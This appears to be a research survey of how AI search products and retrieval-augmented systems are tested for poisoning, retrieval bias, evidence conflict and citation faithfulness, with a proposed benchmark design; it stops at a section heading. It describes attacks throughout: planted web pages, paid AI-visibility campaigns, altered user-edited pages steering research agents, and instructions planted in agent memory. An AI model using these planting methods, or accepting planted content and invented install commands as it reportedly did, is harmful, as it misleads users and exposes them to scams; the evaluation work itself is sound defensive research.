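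To measure false belief, a tester needs both right and wrong answers, each with and without citations. If citations raise trust equally in both, they make readers more trusting but no better at judging. Helpful citations would raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers should cite a source that contradicts them, and others a planted page that supports them. A customer who reads "90 days" and opens a citation to the current policy will find 30 and can correct the mistake. If the citation leads to the planted page, the customer will find 90 there and may end up more confident in the wrong answer than someone who never clicked.

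## Audits of AI search products in use

Outside researchers can't add and remove documents at will in the collections that ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity search, as they can in a test corpus, so they test these products in two other ways. In an audit, they ask a product questions and score its answers. In a planting study, they first publish harmless invented content on the web and then ask the product about it. Audits can find errors of any kind but seldom show what caused them. Planting studies let researchers trace an answer to a particular page, but only for content they wrote themselves.

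### News answers

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University audited eight AI search products in February 2025 and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The team drew ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every product an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The excerpts were easy to trace, since a Google search for any of them returned the original article among the first three results. The team checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and web address.

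More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Two paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Their ranking against the free versions would therefore depend on whether a benchmark counted only right answers or only wrong ones.

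In 200 queries to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. Other products sometimes linked to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News. A check of whether the cited page supports the answer would pass such a link because the copy has the same text, but the original publisher loses the credit.

The 60% figure is an error rate for identifying excerpts, which few people ask a chatbot to do, so it doesn't measure errors on ordinary news questions. Some publishers also blocked the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A product could reasonably have declined to answer in those cases, so the test combines failures to find an article with failures to decline when it couldn't be found. The team ran each query once, which doesn't bias the overall rate but can't distinguish a product that always fails on an article from one that fails half the time.

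The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested AI assistants in conditions closer to normal use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that its source didn't contain.

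The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls to about 34% and the sourcing rate to about 18%.

In one example, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact, altered the quotation, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this information. Even with a correct link, the answer would still have presented satire as news.

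The study's design may have contributed to some of the sourcing errors. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't add. This instruction could have led a product to credit the broadcaster for something found elsewhere. The raters knew their own coverage well, but they also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI products use that coverage.

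The choice of questions also affected the results. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The only comparison over time covers the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The team updated its method between the rounds, so some of the improvement may not be real. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the participating broadcaster DW, adds that the EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis.

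### Shopping answers

A bad source can cost a shopper money even if every sentence in the answer is true. In November 2026, the company Podqi tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity direct people to sites that impersonate real retailers, revive defunct ones or sell knockoffs. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the questions covered about 151 brands and asked, for example, where to buy a brand or whether it ships abroad. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

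Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports a sample of 6,795 answers. If each product gave a third of them, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. ChatGPT warned about the site in 24% of the cases where it showed one. The warning rate across all three products was only 9%, so Gemini and Perplexity together must have warned in roughly 3% of their cases.

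These rates also depend on the questions asked. Questions about smaller brands and regional websites produced more risky links, so a test with more questions about large brands would probably have given lower rates.

To separate stable errors from random ones, Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. Repetition rules out one-off errors, but a conflict between two chatbots doesn't show which is wrong. Two prices can also differ because they come from different shops.

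A product's ranking in one audit does not reliably predict its ranking in another. In the EBU's study of news answers, Perplexity had the fewest significant issues and Gemini had the most. In Podqi's audit, Perplexity showed the largest number of risky shops and Gemini showed the smallest. The tests were more than a year apart, so changes in the products may explain part of the reversal.

### Invented content on the live web

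According to Futurism, a BBC journalist wrote a blog post in early 2026 falsely claiming to be a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users. Because the journalist had invented the claim, the post was almost certainly its source. But one success doesn't show how often planting false claims works. To measure that, researchers need to test many topics and record the failures.

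Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten products, four of them English-language (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity). They posted articles on public websites about an invented concept, an invented product and a real debate about technology. Each article contained markers, distinctive phrases or figures that the team could recognise later. Before posting the articles, the team checked that the markers did not appear in the products' answers or in web searches. After posting them, it asked the products the same questions every day for a week.

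Eight of the ten products, including all four English-language ones, cited the articles about the invented concept within the week. Of those four, only Perplexity cited the articles about the debate, and none cited those about the invented product. The table covers answers about the concept from the day each product first cited a planted article.

| Product | Answers | Cited a planted article | Repeated a marker |
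|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

A citation doesn't show that the planted claims reached the reader. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 answers without repeating any marker. It may have used other parts of the text, or it may have cited pages it didn't use in the answer, which would be a failure of citation faithfulness. The percentages leave out the days before the first citation, so they are higher than they would be for the whole week. Over the full week and all three topics, the ten products cited a planted article in 17.5% of 1,004 answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%.

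A further test suggests that the result for the concept was not a fluke, despite the poor results for the other two topics. The team invented ten more topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and nine of them produced a citation or marker in at least one product. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the posts. The number of products that cited them ranged from zero to eight, depending on the topic.

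It isn't clear why the first invented product did so badly, since it was new to the web, like the concept. The questions were requests for comparisons and buying advice, so pages about real products may have crowded it out. That would fit the laboratory finding that attacks succeed less often when the corpus has more correct text on the subject. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, because their topics differed in several ways at once.

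Correcting or removing a false page doesn't always change AI answers immediately. The team deleted all the articles from the first experiment after 11 days, but the Chinese product Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

The same study used exposure measures, which researchers also apply to retrievers, to assess how heavily each product relies on a few websites. Across 120 questions, the 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations, the lowest share for any product, and 70.8% of Wenxin's, the highest. Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other products. This ratio probably exaggerates the favouritism, because the other products include English-language ones that rarely cite Chinese sites.

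A second planting study, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), examined data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. Pages on a long-established website appeared in 56% of the answers about their claims, while pages on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own never appeared. The search engines, rather than the language models, may therefore have kept those pages out.

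The 31% includes answers that cited the page only to cast doubt on it. Of the 149 answers that cited or used the page's content, 40 included a warning or hedging. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on the content without caution. Sceptical questions had no clear effect on how often the page appeared. But among answers that used its content, 41% of those to sceptical questions carried a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions.

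Both studies measured what happens once somebody asks about the planted subject. People would seldom ask about an unknown term unless someone had mentioned it to them, and neither study estimates how often that happens. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues excluded medical, financial and electoral subjects, and both teams relied mostly on invented claims that no reliable page contradicted. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much one false page would affect an answer when many reliable pages contradict it.

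Researchers can test riskier content without posting it by altering search results on their own machines. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) did this with research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. On 176 questions, pages that ordinary users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of what three open agents retrieved. They also made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research.

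The team then intercepted the open agents' search results and added a short recommendation, such as one for a nonexistent restaurant, to one such page. When the search returned the altered result, the agents' reports mentioned the invented name 38% to 51% of the time. The rate over all reports would be lower, because the search didn't always return that page. In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, altering one page could lead the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

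Zhang and colleagues couldn't fully test the attack on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, whose searches run on the companies' own servers. Gemini relies on user-written pages, so it could plausibly have the same weakness, but the study didn't measure this.

### Deliberate campaigns

Some companies already sell visibility in AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 of them and paid one $14 to publicise an invented research technique. The provider put out 13 posts within half an hour. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This confirms that the service can work, but one purchase is not enough to estimate its success rate.

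Governments have also paid for such content. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an August 2026 report in *The Guardian* about an attempt to make chatbots give pro-Israel arguments. A website posing as an American think tank published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is good evidence of an attempt, but to show that it worked, a tester would need answers to the same questions from before and after the site appeared.

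Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and others that found Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in the responses of several popular language models. The study linked the sites' presence to data voids (subjects with little reliable coverage) rather than to the volume of propaganda on the web. If this is right, adding reliable pages on those subjects might help more than removing some of the false ones.

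After an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper became public, several online communities, including a Reddit forum about medical supplements, reported malicious posts intended to influence AI answers and changed how they moderate. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that Reddit responded to the research by saying it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns.

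The evidence that scammers targeted AI is weaker for cloned shops. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT had linked to fake versions of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake shops stole payment details and delivered nothing. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) quotes Ask Silver's suspicion that someone may have poisoned ChatGPT's sources on purpose. But a scammer could also clone a shop to catch anyone who searches the web. ChatGPT failed to reject the fake shops whether or not the scammers were targeting AI.

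### Tracing an error from outside

Audits show that these failures happen in products people use, which laboratory attack rates can't establish. Finding the cause of a particular failure is much harder, because distinguishing search errors from generation errors requires a record of the retrieved pages, which most of these products don't expose.

Citations show little of what a product retrieved. Guerra and colleagues could check this for ChatGPT because its interface exposed records of its searches. For a set of hard research questions, ChatGPT cited 229 (2.4%) of the 9,587 retrieved pages they analysed. The share is probably higher for ordinary questions, which need fewer searches. The team reported the exposed search queries to OpenAI as a vulnerability because attackers could use them too, but hiding the queries would also remove information that auditors need.

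Testers can learn more by asking about websites they run themselves. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes tests of products from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in which the researchers changed their own pages and read the server's access log. The log shows whether a product requested the page, but not how the generator used it. If the product requested the page and the answer is still wrong, the error probably arose after the search. On other people's sites, the researchers could see only the answer, and could repeat only their tests of how products handle different file types and whether answers are out of date.

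An auditor also can't do a proper clean run. Deleting a page from the web is the nearest equivalent, but Doubao has cited deleted articles, which shows that a product may keep its own copy. Products also change during a test. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily and took their final sample once more than 80% of the outcomes for each model matched the previous run, so almost a fifth could still have changed since that run. When an audit's results improve from one year to the next, the reason may be a better model, a different index or better pages on the web.

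Finally, auditors often choose questions that are likely to expose errors. This finds failures efficiently but can't show how often users encounter them. Suppose that a product has significant issues in 48% of its answers about disputed news and 9% of its answers about simple facts, the highest and lowest rates for individual questions in the EBU study. The overall rate is about 13% if one question in ten is about disputed news, and about 29% if half are. Search companies' query logs would show which mix is closer to real use, but the companies don't publish them.

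## What the existing benchmarks leave untested

An auditor who finds a wrong answer in a commercial product can rarely tell which step produced it. Laboratory benchmarks can control the steps, but most control only one or two. The table compares eleven benchmarks. "Yes" means the benchmark deliberately creates the condition or scores the outcome separately. "Partly" means it does so only in a side test or for a narrow case.

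| Benchmark | Poisoning | Retrieval bias | Evidence conflict | Citation support | Citation faithfulness | Misleading output | Live retriever or fixed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Fixed |
| CRAG | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Saved web pages |
| TREC RAG | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Either |
| ColDeR | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Live |
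| RAG Security Bench | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Live |
| SafeRAG | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Both |
| RAGStress | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Live |
| RAMDocs | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Fixed |
| ALCE | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Live |
| CiteShade | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fixed |
| RAG-Safety-Bench | No | No | No | No | No | Harm only | Fixed |

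Only ColDeR isolates retrieval bias, and only CiteShade tests citation faithfulness. TREC RAG and ALCE check citations in systems that run a real search, but neither plants false documents. CiteShade plants them but gives the sources directly to the generator. As a result, none of the eleven benchmarks follows a planted page from ranking to citation. Fixing the context is often deliberate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, for example, supplied the documents themselves so that retriever quality couldn't affect their results.

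### What general benchmarks assume about the corpus

The first three rows are general tests of RAG quality, and they mostly treat the corpus as trustworthy. RGB (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how models handle false documents. Yang and colleagues' RAGStress paper summarises RGB as covering four abilities: coping with noise, declining when the documents lack an answer, combining information, and resisting false statements. The test of resistance to false statements uses questions that the model can already answer, and it includes a warning that the documents may contain errors. Real systems often get no such warning, and retrieval matters most for questions that the model can't answer without it.

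CRAG, which Meta researchers and others published in the same year, provides saved web pages and simulated search tools. The pages can be irrelevant or out of date, but nobody planted them. CRAG scores a right answer 1, a missing answer 0 and a wrong answer -1. This is useful for safety work because a system scores higher on average if it abstains whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

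In the RAG track at TREC, an annual evaluation that NIST organises, participants search a large collection of web text or work from a supplied list of passages. Assessors check whether cited passages support the sentences that cite them, and whether the answer contains the key facts on a checklist. The checklist comes from passages judged relevant to the question. If one of those passages contained a planted falsehood, the falsehood could become a key fact, and a system would earn credit for repeating it.

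### Gaps in the security literature

Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on secure RAG that had appeared by the end of April 2026. Of these, 64 were mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and only 15 about evaluation. These proportions don't describe the whole field, because experts chose 132 of the 552 works that passed full-text screening and later added three from other sources.

Fourteen of the 15 evaluations mainly use questions or records fixed in advance. The exception is KE-Bench, which measures how much of a private corpus an attacker can extract over many queries, so it doesn't cover false answers. PoisonArena goes partly beyond fixed questions by trying planted texts on reworded ones. In 31 of the 64 attack papers, however, the attacker aims for an aggregate effect over unknown future questions or unknown records. For example, a company that wants better publicity needs a small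 shift in the answers to thousands of questions whose wording it can't predict. An ASR over 100 chosen questions could easily miss that shift.

Defences also tend to start later in the pipeline than attacks. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that begin in the corpus but only four defences that begin there. They name only RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable examples of defences tested against attackers who knew about them. Such tests matter because a filter for odd-looking text may stop earlier attacks but fail once an attacker writes fluently. Several benchmarks, including SafeRAG, insert attacks at more than one stage, but no shared test software lets researchers try any attack against any defence across all the stages. Success rates from different defence papers are therefore not comparable.

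The review leaves out benchmarks of ordinary answer quality, and its map of evaluations has no separate category for citations or retrieval bias. The gaps in the table above are therefore in addition to those counted in the review.

### Four combinations without a test

**Poison retrieved because of a known retriever bias.** Poisoning benchmarks can record whether planted text reaches the top $k$ results, and bias tests record which features make a retriever rank text higher. The missing experiment is to plant the same false claim in two versions, one with a feature known to raise its rank and one without. Suppose the feature doubles the chance of retrieval from 30% to 60%, and the generator gives the attacker's answer half the time when the text is retrieved and never otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) then rises from 15% to 30%. An operator who sees only the 30% might replace the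 generator, unaware that a retriever without this bias could halve the rate.

Fayyaz and colleagues came close with a decoy that also stated a false answer, but they gave it to the generator without any correct documents.

**Conflicts missed in retrieval.** Conflict benchmarks usually give the generator both sides. If the planted page is absent and the shop's assistant retrieves one page, it gets only the outdated policy and can't disclose the conflict. Its answer of 60 days still earns full marks for what Gan and colleagues call faithfulness, because it agrees with everything the assistant received.

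The effect on a benchmark score could be large. Suppose the corpus contains contradictory pages for 100 questions, the retriever finds both sides for 40 of them, and the generator discloses the conflict in 30 of those cases. A test with fixed contexts would report a disclosure rate of 75%, but users would learn of the conflict for only 30% of the questions. To measure the second figure, a tester has to label conflicts in the corpus, not just in the search results.

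The existing benchmarks do not test whether a defence removes true evidence that is in the minority. Suppose the assistant retrieves three copies of the old 60-day policy, the planted 90-day page and the current 30-day policy. A filter that keeps only passages that agree with each other would discard both the planted page and the current policy. The attack success rate would fall to zero because the attacker wanted the answer to be 90 days, but the assistant would tell every customer 60 days instead of the correct 30.

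Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested some of the side effects of defences, though not this one. They ran each question with a clean and a poisoned corpus, both with and without a defence. Let $P$ be the share of questions on which the defence stops the attacker's answer under poisoning, and $J$ the share on which that answer appears only with the defence on. The net reduction is

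$$N = P - J$$

Dahal and Xiong tested their adapted version of TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage per question. It stopped the attacker's answer on 20 of 100 questions but introduced it on 20 others, so there was no net reduction. These figures came from string matching, which also counts answers that mention the attacker's claim only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed cases, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. A judge model that counted only answers endorsing the attacker's claim found 35 without the defence and 11 with it. By this measure TrustRAG outperformed the other two defences, although string matching had shown no net benefit from the same outputs.

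A defense can reduce the number of attacker's answers without increasing the number of correct ones. On 200 other questions with a clean corpus, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, so it remains unknown whether TrustRAG makes answers worse for ordinary users. On HotpotQA, two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 attacker's answers when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five. With five, planted passages made up most of the retrieved text, which probably left too few genuine passages for the planted ones to stand out.

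**Correcting a citation can hide a corrupted answer.** Suppose a planted forum post says 60 days, and the assistant repeats that figure and cites the post. A tool that repairs citations might replace the post with the shop's old policy, which gives the same figure and looks official. The new citation supports the claim, but the answer is still wrong. The reader now has less reason to doubt it, and the operator can no longer use the citation to trace the error to the planted post.

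Existing scores could reward a system for changing its citation while leaving the answer wrong. Guo tried a defence that flags answers with a large causal citation gap and removes their most influential source. This lowered the rate of citation laundering, in which a wrong answer credits the trusted source, from 13% to 7%, but the rate would also fall if only the citation changed. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that a system can do well on one dimension of citation quality while failing on another, so its dataset records whether the source suits the question as well as whether the answer is faithful to the source.

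### Agents that search again, remember and act

Most of these benchmarks assume one search followed by one answer, but a search agent decides what to look for, which pages to open and when to stop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that each new search is another chance for the agent to encounter planted instructions. More searching could also find evidence that a page is false, so experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

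*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests agents in four invented worlds with 15,476 articles, so that models can't answer from parametric knowledge. It puts one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and the agent could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5 hardly searched more with the false article than without it, averaging 6.61 calls instead of 6.45. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

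Shah and Ozgur suggest that the agents put too much trust in the top result, but they tested the false article only in that position. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found that rank made little difference in their benchmark, SearchGEO. Attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources supported the false claim, but repeating one source did not have this effect. Another feature of the invented worlds may explain the collapse. No single true article contained a complete answer, whereas the false one was written for the question's topic and made detailed claims about it. The agents may have preferred the easier source wherever it ranked.

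*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through more of the process with its benchmark, HAE-GEO. Agents give shopping advice using 72,039 real web pages and 770 added pages about invented brands. The benchmark records whether an agent encounters an invented brand, provisionally accepts it, checks it against independent evidence, recommends it, or drops it after checking. The false claims are stated plainly, placed inside ordinary guides and reviews, or given apparent support from ratings or certificates.

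The two models that Bi and colleagues tested both ways recommended invented brands less often when they searched repeatedly than when they searched once, even when the comparison was limited to questions on which both versions had encountered the brand. But the agents didn't become reliably better at recognising why the evidence was bad. The warning in *SoK* may still hold for planted instructions, which HAE-GEO doesn't include.

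A prompt urging caution raised the rate of independent checking from about 2% to 17% across ten models. Under that prompt, only 23 agent runs accepted a brand and then obtained independent evidence about it, and 17 of those recovered. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to recovery, but their counts suggest that agents usually recover when they check and seldom check after accepting a brand. The sample of 23 is too small to estimate the recovery rate precisely.

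An agent's memory can extend an attack beyond the conversation where it starts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that earlier agent-security benchmarks measured an attack's effect within the same session. Its benchmark, MPBench, separately scores whether an agent stores planted text and whether the agent later retrieves it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting an instruction once and then giving the agent further ordinary tasks. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and an attack not tuned to any memory system.

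| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost as often as A-MEM but retrieved it far less often, and a test of storage alone would miss this difference. In longer runs that began with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, attacks affected between zero and 5.3% of later tasks, even when they were tuned to each system.

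MemoryDojo plants instructions, not false facts, so it is closer to a test of prompt injection. An equivalent test for RAG would check whether an assistant that reads "90 days" on a planted page remembers it as the shop's policy and repeats it after the operator has deleted the page. Source deletion would not detect this error, because the false figure would no longer come from a retrieved document. A tester would have to delete the memory as well.

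If an agent acts on a false recommendation, the result can be a security breach. In a side test for SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-on "skills" for agents, where a recommendation becomes an install command. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases when several planted sources agreed, although GPT-5.4 mini had given the attacker's recommendation in only 0.8% of cases in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had never given the attacker's recommendation in the main test, made the opposite mistake and rejected a legitimate agent framework in eight of ten cases with nothing planted. The samples are small, but they suggest that safe advice on ordinary products doesn't guarantee safe actions.

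### Why harmless filler and harmful decoys can both be real

Some results from different kinds of study seem to contradict each other. In RAGStress, off-topic filler barely lowered accuracy. But in the retriever tests, decoys without the answer nearly always outranked the correct document, and models did slightly worse with only a decoy than with no document.

The results differ because Yang and colleagues added their filler to articles that still gave the right option. Every article the retriever could return contained filler, so the right one never competed with a decoy written to outrank it. The two results are compatible because extra text does little harm if the answer stays in the retrieved documents, but a decoy that replaces the answer does a lot. Rerunning RAGStress with the answer deleted from the filler documents would test this explanation.

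### Why attacks do better in the laboratory

Even in RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions. By contrast, in one of the two studies that planted content on the live web, 7.5% of answers repeated a planted marker. In the other, 22% of answers passed on planted content without caution.

One possible reason is that laboratory attackers know more about their target than real attackers do. Tran and colleagues note that many attacks depend on access to the internals of the retriever or generator, so they may not work on deployed systems. Such access explains little of PoisonedRAG's success, because having the retriever's parameters barely helped it in RAG Security Bench.

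Placement explains more, because a researcher can put a page straight into a test corpus, while a search engine has to find a web page, index it and rank it. That obstacle alone could explain why some of Guerra and colleagues' pages never appeared in any answer. When researchers altered a page that an agent's search returned, the agents mentioned the invented name 38% to 51% of the time. That is close to the 52.1% that Korn measured for an ordinary pipeline once it had retrieved a plain false passage. The models and claims differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but low overall rates on the live web don't mean that models resist false pages once they receive them.

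Placement is only part of the explanation, though. SearchGEO guarantees that planted pages appear in the relevant search results, yet attacks succeeded in only 13.4% of cases on average, ranging from zero to 31.4% across 13 models. At least seven of the ten results in each attacked search were genuine, which may have helped the models resist. In HAE-GEO, models with an ordinary prompt recommended an invented brand in 27% to 69% of the cases where they encountered one. Part of that difference may come from scoring, since HAE-GEO counts even weak endorsements such as "worth considering".

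The live studies mostly planted invented claims that no reliable page contradicted, whereas laboratory attacks usually have to displace a known right answer. This difference should have narrowed the gap between laboratory and web results, so placement may be an even bigger obstacle than the raw rates suggest. Confirming this would require the search records of commercial products, which *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a study of those products' citations, couldn't observe.

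## How one test suite could measure all five failures

Researchers have already tried most of the parts needed for a suite that covers poisoning, retrieval bias, evidence conflict, citation distortion and misleading answers. The design below is a proposal for combining them, and its figures for the shop and for Systems A and B are invented.

### What one test item contains

Each item has a question and a small set of pages, which the tester adds to a much larger corpus so that the retriever has to find them. For the online shop, an item might look like this:

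| Entry | Online shop |
|---|---|
| Question | "How long do I have to return an item?" |
| True page | Current policy: goods must reach the warehouse within 30 days |
| False page | Planted forum post: 90 days |
| Genuine disagreement and its cause | Last year's policy: 60 days (outdated source) |
| Decoys | Pages about packing and postage that give no time limit |
| Acceptable answers | 30 days, with the warehouse condition |
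| Acceptable citations | The current policy, or another page that independently gives the same rule |
| Clean run | The same question and settings without the forum post |

The false figure must differ from every genuine one. If the planted page gave 60 days, as the outdated policy does, an answer of "60 days" could have come from either. Each page also needs a hidden identifier that links it to its question. The code for *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack paper, counts a hit whenever any planted document is retrieved, even one written for a different question, so its hit rate doesn't measure how often a question retrieved its own planted document.

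The suite should score the generator on the pages it received and the whole system on the pages in the corpus. If the retriever misses the current policy, abstaining is the best the generator can do, but the customer still doesn't get an answer that was in the shop's corpus.

The item also records the cause of any disagreement, because the right response depends on that cause. Wang and colleagues warn that solutions to ambiguity and misinformation can work against each other.

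### Eight conditions

The suite has three switches: contamination, retrieval skew and genuine disagreement. Each can be on or off, which makes $2^3 = 8$ conditions.

| Condition | Planted page | Retrieval skew | Genuine disagreement | Time limits in the corpus | Its clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 30 | – |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | 30, 90 | Condition 1 |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | 30 | – |
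| 4 | On | On | Off | 30, 90 | Condition 3 |
| 5 | Off | Off | On | 30, 60 | – |
| 6 | On | Off | On | 30, 60, 90 | Condition 5 |
| 7 | Off | On | On | 30, 60 | – |
| 8 | On | On | On | 30, 60, 90 | Condition 7 |

With the skew off, all of an item's pages have similar lengths and make their main point in the same place. With it on, every page except the current policy is short and opens with the customer's question, two features that retrievers tend to favour. Because that wording could also influence the generator, the tester can store both wordings in the index but always pass on the neutral one, so that the skew changes only which pages the generator receives and in what order. An item also needs enough decoys, because if $k$ is 5 and only two other pages are about returns, the current policy will nearly always reach the top five whatever the skew.

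With 700 questions and five systems, the eight conditions require

$$700 \times 5 \times 8 = 28{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

This is a realistic number. Yang and colleagues also used 700 questions for RAGStress, making 52,500 runs, and say that sample size is feasible within a one-day budget for paid model access. With 700 questions, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the questions split evenly among three causes of disagreement, the margin for each cause is about 6.4 points.

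Testing each system without any documents, to find out what it can answer from its training alone, adds another 3,500 runs. Source deletion, which removes each of five retrieved pages in turn, would add 140,000 runs if the tester did it for every answer, so it makes sense to use it only on every answer that gives the attacker's claim and a random sample of the others.

The eight conditions also show whether one problem makes another worse. Let $r_1$ to $r_4$ be the shares of runs that give the attacker's answer in conditions 1 to 4. The extra harm that poison does when retrieval is skewed is

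$$(r_4 - r_3) - (r_2 - r_1)$$

If the planted page raises the rate from 2% to 12% without the skew and from 3% to 33% with it, the skew accounts for 20 of the 30 points of harm.

The tester should publish the four rates as well as the result, since a contrast like this can improve for the wrong reason. Dahal and Xiong calculated how much a defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean runs. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, the gap narrowed by 12 points on string matching because the attacker's answer became 12 points more common in the clean runs, while the poisoned rate did not change.

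### Separating poison from genuine disagreement

A generator that receives both the planted page and the current policy has conflicting evidence, even when the switch for genuine disagreement is off. No design can avoid this, because the false claim contradicts the true one. The tester can still separate the two problems by defining the switch by the cause of the conflict. "Genuine disagreement" then covers only disagreement between pages that nobody planted, and the conflict in condition 2 is classed as one due to misinformation.

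The log of retrieved pages also separates two kinds of run within condition 2. In some runs, the generator receives only the planted page, so any error comes from relying on a false document with no other page to contradict it. In others, it receives both pages, which conflict. Comparing these groups directly could mislead because they contain different questions. For a subset of items, the tester should therefore skip the search and give the generator each combination of pages for the same question.

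Yigit-Sert (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*. GPT-4o first answered 100 questions without documents and got 74 right. It then answered them again with three passages, of which between zero and three were false. Of the 74 questions it had got right, it no longer answered 28 correctly when no passages were false, 31 when one was, 34 when two were and 42 when all three were. Replacing the last true passage with a false one therefore did more damage than replacing the first, though the differences are only a few questions each.

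### Following a planted page stage by stage

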